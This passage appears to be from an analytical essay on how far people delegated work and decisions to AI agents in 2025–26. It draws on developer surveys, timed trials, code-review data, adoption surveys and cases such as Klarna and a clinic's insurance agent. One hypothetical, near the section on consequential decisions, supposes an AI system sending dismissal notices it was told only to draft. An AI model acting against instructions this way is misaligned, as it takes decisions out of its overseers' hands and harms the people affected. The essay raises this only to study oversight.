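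METR's estimate is also for tasks that the model completes half the time. A developer who wouldn't let an agent work unsupervised on a live payment system at those odds isn't underusing it. How much autonomy a model can "handle" depends on how much harm its failures would do, which is little for a test script but may be a great deal for a deployment.

Reports from users point to limits in the agents as well as caution in people. In SWE-chat, developers committed only 59% of the code that agents produced. Fortune (2026) reported in February that early users of always-on agents found the agents' autonomy fragile, unpredictable and laborious to manage. Agents probably did have some unused capacity, especially among newcomers who kept the default settings, but the logs can't show how much of it people could have used safely.

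People handed over bigger jobs in the months that followed. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users asked Codex for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. Models had also improved by then, so this doesn't show that people were catching up with what earlier models could already do. The figure includes users who made only one such request, and it doesn't measure how closely people checked the results.

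## Surveys of developers and experiments on their work

A session log doesn't record the checking a developer does afterwards in another program, or why she gave the agent the job. Researchers can ask developers about both. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from that February and August. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that staff estimated they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to it.

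### What "fully delegate" meant

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* of its staff doesn't define what it means to fully delegate work. Consider an engineer who gives Claude eight of every ten bugs she handles and reads each fix before merging it. She fully delegates 80% of her bugs if that means handing over the whole job, but none if it means never checking the result. The first meaning is task delegation, and the second is much closer to decision delegation.

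Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have thought of tasks that need no verification and others of tasks that need light oversight. It concludes that staff applied a strict standard, because many explained their answers by saying that they worked back and forth with Claude and checked its output, especially when the stakes were high. This is probably true of most respondents, which would mean that people who knew Claude unusually well thought in mid-2025 that they had to check most of its work.

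The question was also about what staff *could* delegate, which may differ from what they did. An engineer who would trust Claude with 15% of her work might still check all of it, while a colleague who agreed with her might approve half of his work unread before a deadline. Respondents answered in bands of 20 percentage points, so the lowest band covered both people who would delegate nothing and people who would delegate nearly a day's work each week.

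Respondents gave their names, and employees of the company that sells Claude have some reason to overstate how useful it is. That bias would raise the delegation figure, which makes a low answer more credible. But engineers may have been reluctant to tell their employer that they shipped work without checking it. About half of the respondents answered a general Slack post, and the rest were the 31% who replied to direct messages, so people with strong opinions about Claude may be overrepresented.

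### What staff handed over and what they kept

In the interviews, engineers said they tended to give Claude work that was self-contained, low-stakes, dull or easy to check. One sent throwaway debugging and research code "straight to Claude" but did design problems by hand. Respondents estimated that they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude, and that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of it. They consistently kept for themselves strategy, high-level thinking and design choices that depend on knowing the organization or on "taste".

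This division of labor limits the harm from weak checking, since a mistake in a throwaway script does little damage. But some engineers used Claude for things they knew little about, where they were less able to judge the result. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a flaw that only someone with experience would have recognized. Another engineer compared Claude Code to Google Maps. The engineer had first used Maps only on unfamiliar routes but now followed it on the daily commute, trusting that it had considered all the options. Someone who relies on Claude Code that way has largely stopped reviewing its choice of method.

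Several people also worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude takes coding skill, which engineers may lose if Claude does most of the coding. An engineer could then review every change as carefully as before but catch fewer errors. Neither the survey nor the logs measure whether engineers had begun to lose this skill.

The transcripts show staff giving Claude longer and harder jobs over the six months:

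| Claude Code at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input (average per transcript) | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, rated 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of use: new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of use: design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Anthropic summarizes the first row as Claude completing about 20 actions before it needs human input, up from about 10. The figure counts actions in the longest run in each transcript, so the typical run was shorter. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public only at the end of February, the baseline month, so some of the change may come from staff learning to use a new tool.

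The tenfold rise in design and planning can be consistent with what staff said they kept for themselves, because an engineer may ask Claude for three possible designs and choose one. In the later logs of outside users, people still made about 70% of the planning decisions. Staff also called the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept a "moving target" that they redrew as models improved. The percentages behind the tenfold rise are shares of Claude Code use, so they don't show what share of Anthropic's total design work was done with Claude. I expect that share was well below 10%, because many staff said they kept design in human hands, but the study doesn't measure it.

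### Developers outside Anthropic

Few developers elsewhere were using agents this heavily in mid-2025. About 49,000 people took part in that year's annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published as *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). Of those who answered the question on agents, 31% used them, including 14% who used them at work every day. Another 38% had no plans to use them.

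The survey defined agents as software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention". A developer who approved each step of an agent's work might reasonably have answered no, so the 31% may understate how many people used products like Claude Code. It's probably a better estimate of how many people thought they were using something autonomous.

Trust in AI tools fell as use grew. *Stack Overflow: Stark Increase in Developers' Distrust of AI Tools* (Shein, 2025) reports that 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, while 33% trusted it. Distrust gives developers a reason to check the output, but it doesn't show that they do. Better evidence of checking is that 66% named AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, since they must have tested the output or read it closely enough to notice.

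Stack Overflow also reports that 76% of developers didn't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring. This overstates the resistance, because the 76% is a share of the 25,349 people who ruled out AI for at least one task. The published response counts make it possible to recalculate the shares among everyone who gave an answer about each task:

| Task | Already mostly or partly use AI | No plans to use AI |
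|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 47% | 24% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 20% | 50% |
| Project planning | 16% | 59% |
| Deployment and monitoring | 10% | 65% |

On either calculation, developers were most willing to use AI to write code, which someone can still reject, and least willing to use it for deployment, where a mistake reaches users. This order would make sense if they wanted to keep the consequential decisions for themselves.

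Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a shorter follow-up survey, which found that overall agent use had almost doubled to 59% by April 2026, with daily use at 37%. Stack Overflow nevertheless described agents as "mostly monitored at work". The two surveys may have reached different people, and neither used a random sample. Our World in Data, a statistics site, notes that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see its annual survey. Even so, sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in a year when GitHub traces and company data also show rapid growth.

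### What developers believed and what the clock showed

These surveys depend on people judging their own work accurately. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, which tested one such judgment. METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI for. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

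Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI than when they could not. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The trial is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of productivity, because the tools have improved so much. It's still a good reason to be careful with self-reports. If experienced programmers misjudged the direction of a change in their own working time, survey answers about how much they delegate or how closely they check could be wrong too. (Time may be harder to judge than whether you read a change before merging it.)

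A slowdown is also compatible with close supervision. The developers accepted only about 44% of what the AI generated, and reading code before rejecting it takes time. In this setting, people still decided which code to use, and doing so took them extra time.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, covering more than 800 tasks:

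| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable measure of the true effect. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the real speedup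 was likely larger than its estimates.

The refusals suggest that by late 2025 some programmers relied on AI enough to turn down paid work on their own projects. That kind of dependence matters for gradual disempowerment. But a developer can depend on AI to type the code and still make every important choice, just as an accountant can with a spreadsheet.

Some participants also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. They can't have been watching that agent closely. This supports the view, based on the session logs, that people mostly checked results after the agent had finished.

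Self-reported gains have kept growing. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent estimated a threefold change in their speed. Estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. Respondents also recalled that, as of March 2025, AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3, though the first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time. They may have been right, since they were not the people in the trial and value is not the same as speed. I'd still give more weight to the logs and the timed tasks than to recollections.

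### Whole tasks and smaller steps

People have a practical reason to stay involved if handing over a whole task works badly. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects the developers had contributed to. The developers thought aloud during sessions of about an hour, and the researchers categorized what the developers did and what they told the agent.

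Participants resolved about half of the issues. Those who split an issue into parts and worked through them with the agent succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole issue at once. People who iterated on the agent's output also did better, although they had trouble trusting its answers and working with it on debugging and testing.

With the payment bug, the first group might have asked the agent to find where the page sends the repeated request, then to suggest a fix, then to write it. The developer could correct a wrong diagnosis before the agent used it to suggest a fix. A developer who pasted in the complaint and waited would see the mistake only after the agent had finished the change.

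The study is small, and the researchers caution against generalizing from it. Participants chose their own approach, so the issues or the people may account for part of the difference. Only three participants had used Cursor before. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a very old model now, and the advantage of splitting a task has probably shrunk as models have become capable of longer jobs. But for early 2025, the result fits what Anthropic's staff said a few months later. Developers handed over the pieces they could check and stayed involved in the rest, partly because that worked.

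### More code, fewer releases

As agents took on longer jobs, developers had much more output to check. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how far the extra code progressed toward release. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. Many apparent non-users use AI privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier.

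Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller for anything closer to a finished product:

| Output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
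| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a packaged version of the software that a project publishes for others to use. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing a pull request or preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between that output and human effort, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human work.

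A simplified version shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the output of the earlier stage and H the human effort, both starting at 1 and weighted equally (an assumption made here). With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of the next stage is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling A raises that output by about 21%, but however large A gets, the rise can't exceed about 26% if H stays the same. A team in this position gains little from more code until people can review it faster or stop reviewing some of it.

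The gap between commits and releases is what we would expect if people still decided what to ship. Had developers widely let agents merge and publish their own work, releases would probably have grown more. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers infer the human bottleneck from the pattern of output and don't measure how long anyone spent on review. Some of the extra commits may not have been valuable enough to justify a release, and software quality is hard to observe in these data. Most of the evidence also comes from public projects, so it leaves out much of the software that companies use internally.

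Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several large marketplaces from mid-2025, but no increase in total use of newly launched apps. So review wasn't the only thing that kept more code from leading to more useful software.

### How one company kept up with review

A company can ease a review bottleneck by asking less of its reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

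The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase reflects company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI was associated with a 1.46-fold increase. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

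Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages are easier to interpret as counts. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Applying the shares gives roughly the following:

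| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without one | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before but couldn't keep pace with the volume. Pull requests that no other person reviewed increased about ninefold, and approvals without a comment nearly tripled. Some silent approvals were surely careful, since a good change may need no comment. But the typical reviewer's commented reviews stayed at around three a month while silent approvals doubled, which looks more like reviewers saving time than a sudden improvement in the code.

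The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-authored change merged. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers treat as essentially flat. I think He and colleagues are right to take this as evidence against a sudden drop in software quality. It's weaker evidence that the reviews were still working, because the merge rate can stay high if reviewers become more lenient, and reverts miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

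The reviews that did happen were not obviously careless. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. AI-authored pull requests were also no less likely to get a human review. The company seems to have cut back on human review of all code, rather than deciding to trust AI-written code in particular. Near the end of the period, it also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

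For changes that took that automatic route, the company had delegated the decision to merge unless the author had checked the code, and the review data don't show whether that happened. The company is also unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and put no limit on spending for them, so other firms may have moved more slowly.

There are mixed signs of a similar shift elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. The human review rate for pull requests without traces of AI stayed near 80% from early 2024 onward. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use in pull requests, so colleagues were already letting much of their work through unreviewed.

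## Agents inside companies

Outside software development, few companies leave records like pull requests that researchers can count. Most evidence on their agents comes from surveys that ask managers whether their company uses AI. A smaller share comes from people who build the agents and can describe what the agents are allowed to do.

### What the adoption surveys counted

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people online in June and July 2025. About 23% reported that their organization was scaling an agentic AI system somewhere, and another 39% that it had begun experimenting with agents. McKinsey defines scaling as expanding the technology's use within at least one business function, according to Revenue Hub, a site that reposted part of the findings. Most organizations scaling agents were doing so in only one or two functions. *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports that no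 more than 10% of respondents were scaling agents in any single function, such as human resources or marketing. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* gives higher figures for some industries, with 24% for technology companies in software engineering and 16% for media and telecom companies in service operations.

The first two figures add up to 62% of organizations at least trying agents, but a company that tested only one agent with one team counts toward that total.

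McKinsey repeated the survey in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. The share of large-company respondents reporting no use of agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth came from companies that had already been trying them. Agents also spread only modestly within companies. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists the leading functions in the new survey as IT at 12%, knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%, with manufacturing last at 3%.

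These are shares of people who chose to answer an online survey, weighted by their country's share of world GDP. The rise at large companies is probably too big to be noise, but the percentages themselves are rough estimates.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a far larger sample, about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups, but asks about AI in general rather than agents. Until the fall of 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that answered yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization. In November the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and 17.3% answered yes.

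Joining the two series makes adoption appear to jump by nearly three-quarters in two months. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, which let firms report AI use in areas like marketing, administration and finance. Under the new wording, adoption was about 18% around the turn of the year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% up to early May. The rate reached 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Adoption therefore grew in 2026, but much more slowly than the break in the series suggests.

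### Why the numbers differ so much

Other surveys from about the same time found much higher rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with one survey of workers and another of senior leaders at US firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

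| What the figure counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| US firms using AI in any business function | End of 2025 | About 18% |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Firms actively using AI, according to their executives | Published in early 2026 | 69% |
| US labor force employed at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |

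Much of the spread in survey estimates comes from whether they count firms or workers. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 910 workers, and only the big firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that has. The effect is smaller but still large in the Census data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to extra questions the bureau asked that winter. According to its abstract, weighting firms by employment raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32%.

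According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve gives further reasons for the gaps. Surveys differ in how much a firm must use AI to count as a user, executives may not know what their staff are doing, and some respondents may want to look up to date. Respondents who say they use AI can still use it very little. More than two-thirds of the executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

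Few of these surveys separate agents from chatbots, but a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its small-business program does. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of the graduates used AI in 2026, but only 18% used agentic AI.

### Adoption and authority

A count of companies using agents, however accurate, does not show which decisions the agents are allowed to make. McKinsey's 2026 survey defines agents by what they can do, as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". That definition includes both agents that never wait for a manager's approval and agents that wait for it after carrying out the steps.

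Two insurers could both tell McKinsey that they are scaling agents in service operations while using them very differently. One insurer's agent might draft replies that 5,000 employees edit and send, while the other's refuses small claims and sends the letters itself. Only the second insurer has delegated a consequential decision, but the first may well have more agents running. If the second insurer's agent were still a trial, that insurer would count only as piloting. Anthropic's figure of 77% automation in API traffic also doesn't show whether consequential decisions were delegated.

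The extra Census questions come somewhat closer to measuring delegation. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to augment tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. This is fairly good evidence that most companies had not handed over much work to AI by early 2026, although the response rate was only about 10%. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because an employee can keep a task and still approve whatever the AI produces.

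The second most common use in the same data, after sales and marketing, was strategy and business development, at 45% of the firms that used AI. That sounds like planning at the top of the company. It could equally be an owner asking a chatbot to summarize a market report. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, half of the respondents who used AI at work said it helped them make better decisions. AI was therefore reaching many decisions as advice, and neither survey recorded how often people simply followed it. (Individual cases involving staff, benefits and contracts give a closer view of that.)

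### How builders described their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, went to the people who build agents. Between April and November 2025 they surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. The main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot with real users. Three of them suggest that people kept close control:

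- 68% of the agents ran at most 10 steps before human intervention.
- 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.
- 92.5% served human users rather than other software.

Every question was optional, so the number of answers varied. The first percentage is based on only 60 answers, the second on 31 and the third on 67. With 31 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. What the results mean also depends on how the questions were worded.

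For the first result, the survey question was how many steps an agent could run before it required the user's input. The user might be an employee, but 40% of the systems mainly served outside customers. A shop's agent, for example, might look up an order, check the returns policy, refuse a refund and wait for the customer to reply. It would have run three or four steps before "human intervention", and the only human involved would be the customer who was refused. A short run limits how far an agent can go wrong before someone notices, but that person may have no power to change the result.

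The 74% figure for human evaluation comes from a question about which methods gave the team confidence that the system consistently produced good output. Respondents could choose several, and 52% used a language model as a judge. Human evaluation included both expert review and having people probe the system with misleading prompts. The 74% could therefore include teams whose specialists approved every output before it took effect, as well as teams that tested the agent thoroughly before launch and then let it act without review.

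Pan and colleagues argue that human users make direct oversight possible. This is plausible for the 52% of systems used mainly by employees, who can usually ignore or correct a bad answer. It is less convincing for systems used by customers, who may not know that an answer is wrong.

The interviews are better evidence on authority because the teams explained what they had allowed their agents to do. Sixteen of the 20 systems followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of those agents investigates failures in live systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan that engineers carry out. In most of these systems, people had made the planning decisions before the agent started, and they often kept the final decision on execution too.

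One system has much more freedom. It moves old code to a new version of a data-processing tool, exploring solutions without a fixed sequence and testing them in an isolated copy of the real environment. The code merges after automated checks pass. Unless someone also reads the changes, this is close to the shop letting the agent release its own fix for the payment bug, though the code is tested much more carefully first.

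#### Why the teams kept agents on short runs

Teams restricted their agents mostly because they couldn't yet rely on them. When practitioners ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first, and only 3% put governance first. The restrictions are therefore good evidence about 2025 but a poor basis for forecasting, because companies have less reason to limit an agent once it makes fewer mistakes.

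Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. They found that prototypes and research systems ran for more steps than deployed ones, which they interpret as teams tightening control once a system has real users. But the gap could also be an early sign of what companies would deploy a year or two later. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same systems for several years, but not by surveying different systems at one time.

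The study has other limits. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events for people who build agents, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Companies that let engineers talk to researchers may supervise their agents better than companies that refuse. The builders described their own systems, which nobody audited. A builder can truthfully report that an expert approves each action without knowing whether the expert reads it first. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

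### A request for insurance approval

One of the 20 cases shows how a person's decision can fit into an agent's work. Before some treatments, a clinic has to get the patient's insurer to agree to pay. This requires finding out what the policy covers and showing that the treatment is medically necessary, which nurses often do on top of their main job. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team whose agents automate much of that preparation.

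The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It completes each step by itself, but it can't change the order or the goal. A second model then scores the confidence of each response. Low-confidence cases go to an expert, and experts also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

| Stage | Who or what does it | Who decides |
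|---|---|---|
| Setting the sequence and goal | The development team | The team, in advance |
| Coverage, necessity and risks | The agent | The agent, within each part |
| Scoring confidence | A second model | The model, which determines who gets an expert's attention |
| Low-confidence cases | An expert | The expert |
| High-confidence cases | An expert for a sample | The expert for the sample; otherwise the nurse, if she checks |
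| Agreeing to pay | The insurer | The insurer |

Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents as assisting nurses, with people as the final decision-makers or verifiers. If a nurse reads each request before it goes out, the nurse is delegating only a task, and the experts are an extra check. The most important fact about the arrangement is therefore how much the nurse checks, which can't be determined from the system's design. Staff use the agent because they are short of time, which also gives them a reason to approve its work quickly.

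As an invented example, suppose the clinic prepares 1,000 requests a month. The second model marks 200 as low-confidence, and experts check 5% of the other 800, which is 40. The remaining 760 get no expert review. If 2% of the high-confidence requests leave out an important fact, 16 requests are faulty, and the experts' sample would include fewer than one of them on average. The team could use the samples to estimate roughly how well the agent performs over a year, but checking them would do little to protect the 16 patients whose requests were faulty.

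Errors could also go unnoticed for a long time. The team learns of them through financial losses or delays in a patient's approval. The insurer makes the formal decision in every case, but a badly prepared request can postpone a patient's treatment before anyone at the clinic knows there was a choice to review.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Companies made some of their boldest claims of autonomy about customer service, and the Swedish payments company Klarna became the best-known example. Its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, started work before 2025. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, Fortune (2024) reported. Klarna's other main claim, according to Gizmodo, was that AI handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within the assistant's first month. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*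 gives a different figure, 75% of chats.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, in what he called an "Uber-type" arrangement. Many outlets reported this as Klarna abandoning AI for humans.

The change was smaller than those reports suggest. DevX reported that the pilot had two agents at the time. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, apart from the freelance agents. The company had also never stopped using people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the new arrangement would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna already used through outsourcing.

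Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. For the 700 full-time agents whose work it was said to do, that would be nearly 3,300 conversations each, or about 155 per working day. A person could manage that only if most conversations took about three minutes. If Klarna also had 3,000 outsourced agents, the assistant was doing about a fifth of the total work (700 / 3,700) while handling two-thirds of the conversations. This estimate is rough, since the figures come from different years and some of the outsourced staff may have answered phones or email. But it suggests that the assistant mostly handled short, easy questions and left the long ones to people.

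Sacra's account of Klarna's later plan, in which AI handles easy questions and people provide VIP service, fits this. Klarna also promised customers, in Siemiatkowski's words, that "there will be always a human if you want".

The "two-thirds of conversations" figure is strong evidence that Klarna automated a large volume of work, but very weak evidence of how much authority it gave the assistant. That depends on what the assistant could settle without an employee. Telling a customer when her next payment is due involves no decision, but refusing to cancel a late fee or rejecting her complaint that a parcel never came does. Klarna's headline numbers count all of these as conversations. They don't show how many ended in a decision about money or which kinds of dispute the assistant had to pass on. The independent reporting on the 2025 change covers quality, cost and hiring, so it doesn't establish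 those limits either.

The option to reach a human is a safeguard, but it works only if the customer uses it. Someone who gets a confident but wrong answer about a refund may accept it. Then the conversation counts as handled, no employee sees it, and the assistant's answer stands. Customers who know the rules or have a lot of money at stake are more likely to insist on one. The share of refusals that employees overturned on appeal would help measure how well this safeguard works, especially alongside the share of customers who appealed.

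Klarna's change of course shows that a company could admit it had automated too much and add people back. It did so because service had suffered, and the public account of that decline comes largely from the chief executive who had championed the assistant. The assistant's workload still kept growing. By early 2026, according to Sacra, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

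## Cases in which AI shaped consequential decisions

In adoption totals, a trivial script counts as much as an employee's dismissal. High-stakes cases, such as those involving people's jobs, hospital contracts, nursing care and a company's live data, help show whether people delegated decisions that mattered.

News coverage of such cases often says that AI "decided", which can mean three different things. Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI system to score attendance. If the company has the system send a dismissal notice to anyone whose score falls below a limit, it has delegated the decision. If the system instead lists names for a manager, and she approves the whole list without opening a file, she has rubber-stamped a recommendation, which also delegates the decision. In the third case, the system acts against instructions, sending notices that the manager told it only to draft. The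 workers get the same letter in all three cases, but in the third nobody delegated the decision, and a more careful reviewer would not have helped because the notices went out without reaching one.

A well-documented case can show that something happened and how, but not how often, because reporters and courts mostly look at cases that went wrong and that somebody noticed. Surveys can estimate how often something happens but are weaker evidence of what happened in any one case, as the best-known figure on AI and dismissals illustrates.

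### What managers told a pollster

In June 2025 the polling platform Pollfish surveyed 1,342 US managers online for Resume Builder, a company that offers résumé templates. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports that 65% used AI at work and that 94% of those used it to make decisions about the people who reported to them. That comes to 61% of the sample, or about 820 managers. The other percentages in the write-up are mostly shares of this group, so they shrink when converted to shares of everyone surveyed:

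| Answer | Managers who use AI to manage people | All managers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to determine promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Use AI to determine terminations | 64% | 39% |
| Let AI decide without human input, often or all the time | 21% | 13% |
| Let AI decide without human input, all the time | 5% | 3% |

The "half" in the title is therefore about right for promotions but too high for firings.

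The wording is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Resume Builder paraphrases its questions, variously using "use", "rely on" and "determine". A manager who had ChatGPT summarize a year of notes before deciding on a raise could reasonably say that she used AI to determine it. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) points out that managers could have been organizing data for performance reviews or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by employment lawyers for Law and the Workplace, concludes that most respondents used AI only to assist with decisions.

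The 21% who often or always let AI decide without human input may not have delegated consequential decisions, because Resume Builder doesn't tie that answer to dismissals. Nearly all of the same managers also used AI to create training materials and development plans, and someone who lets ChatGPT choose the topics for a training day could truthfully give this answer. Nearly all also said they would step in if they disagreed with an AI recommendation, which would require looking at it.

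The sample is weak too. People volunteer for Pollfish surveys and qualify as managers based on their own answers. The Forward's *‘Shocking’ survey about antisemitic hiring based on shaky data* examined an earlier Resume Builder poll of hiring managers on the same platform. Roughly half of those respondents earned less than $50,000 a year, and Resume Builder's spokeswoman acknowledged that the survey was "not scientific". The 2025 poll required a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree, which should exclude some unlikely managers but not people who misreport their income and education.

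Pew Research Center (2020) found that bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of opt-in samples, compared with 1% of panels recruited by random sampling of addresses. In the Resume Builder poll, only about 41 people said that AI made decisions without them all the time. Careless or dishonest respondents could account for much of that group, but they could hardly account for the 61% who said they used AI to manage people at all.

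The OECD ran a more reliable survey, with a representative sample of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, but it asked what software their firms provided instead. Across the six countries, 14% reported tools to sanction poor performance and 23% reported tools to reward good performance, so firms were more cautious where a mistake would hurt the worker. The United States was an exception, with about 90% adoption even for tools that evaluate workers. These figures include software that isn't AI, and a firm can have such a tool without letting it make decisions. Still, the managers' most common concern, reported by 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, which is what one would expect if some of these tools had real influence.

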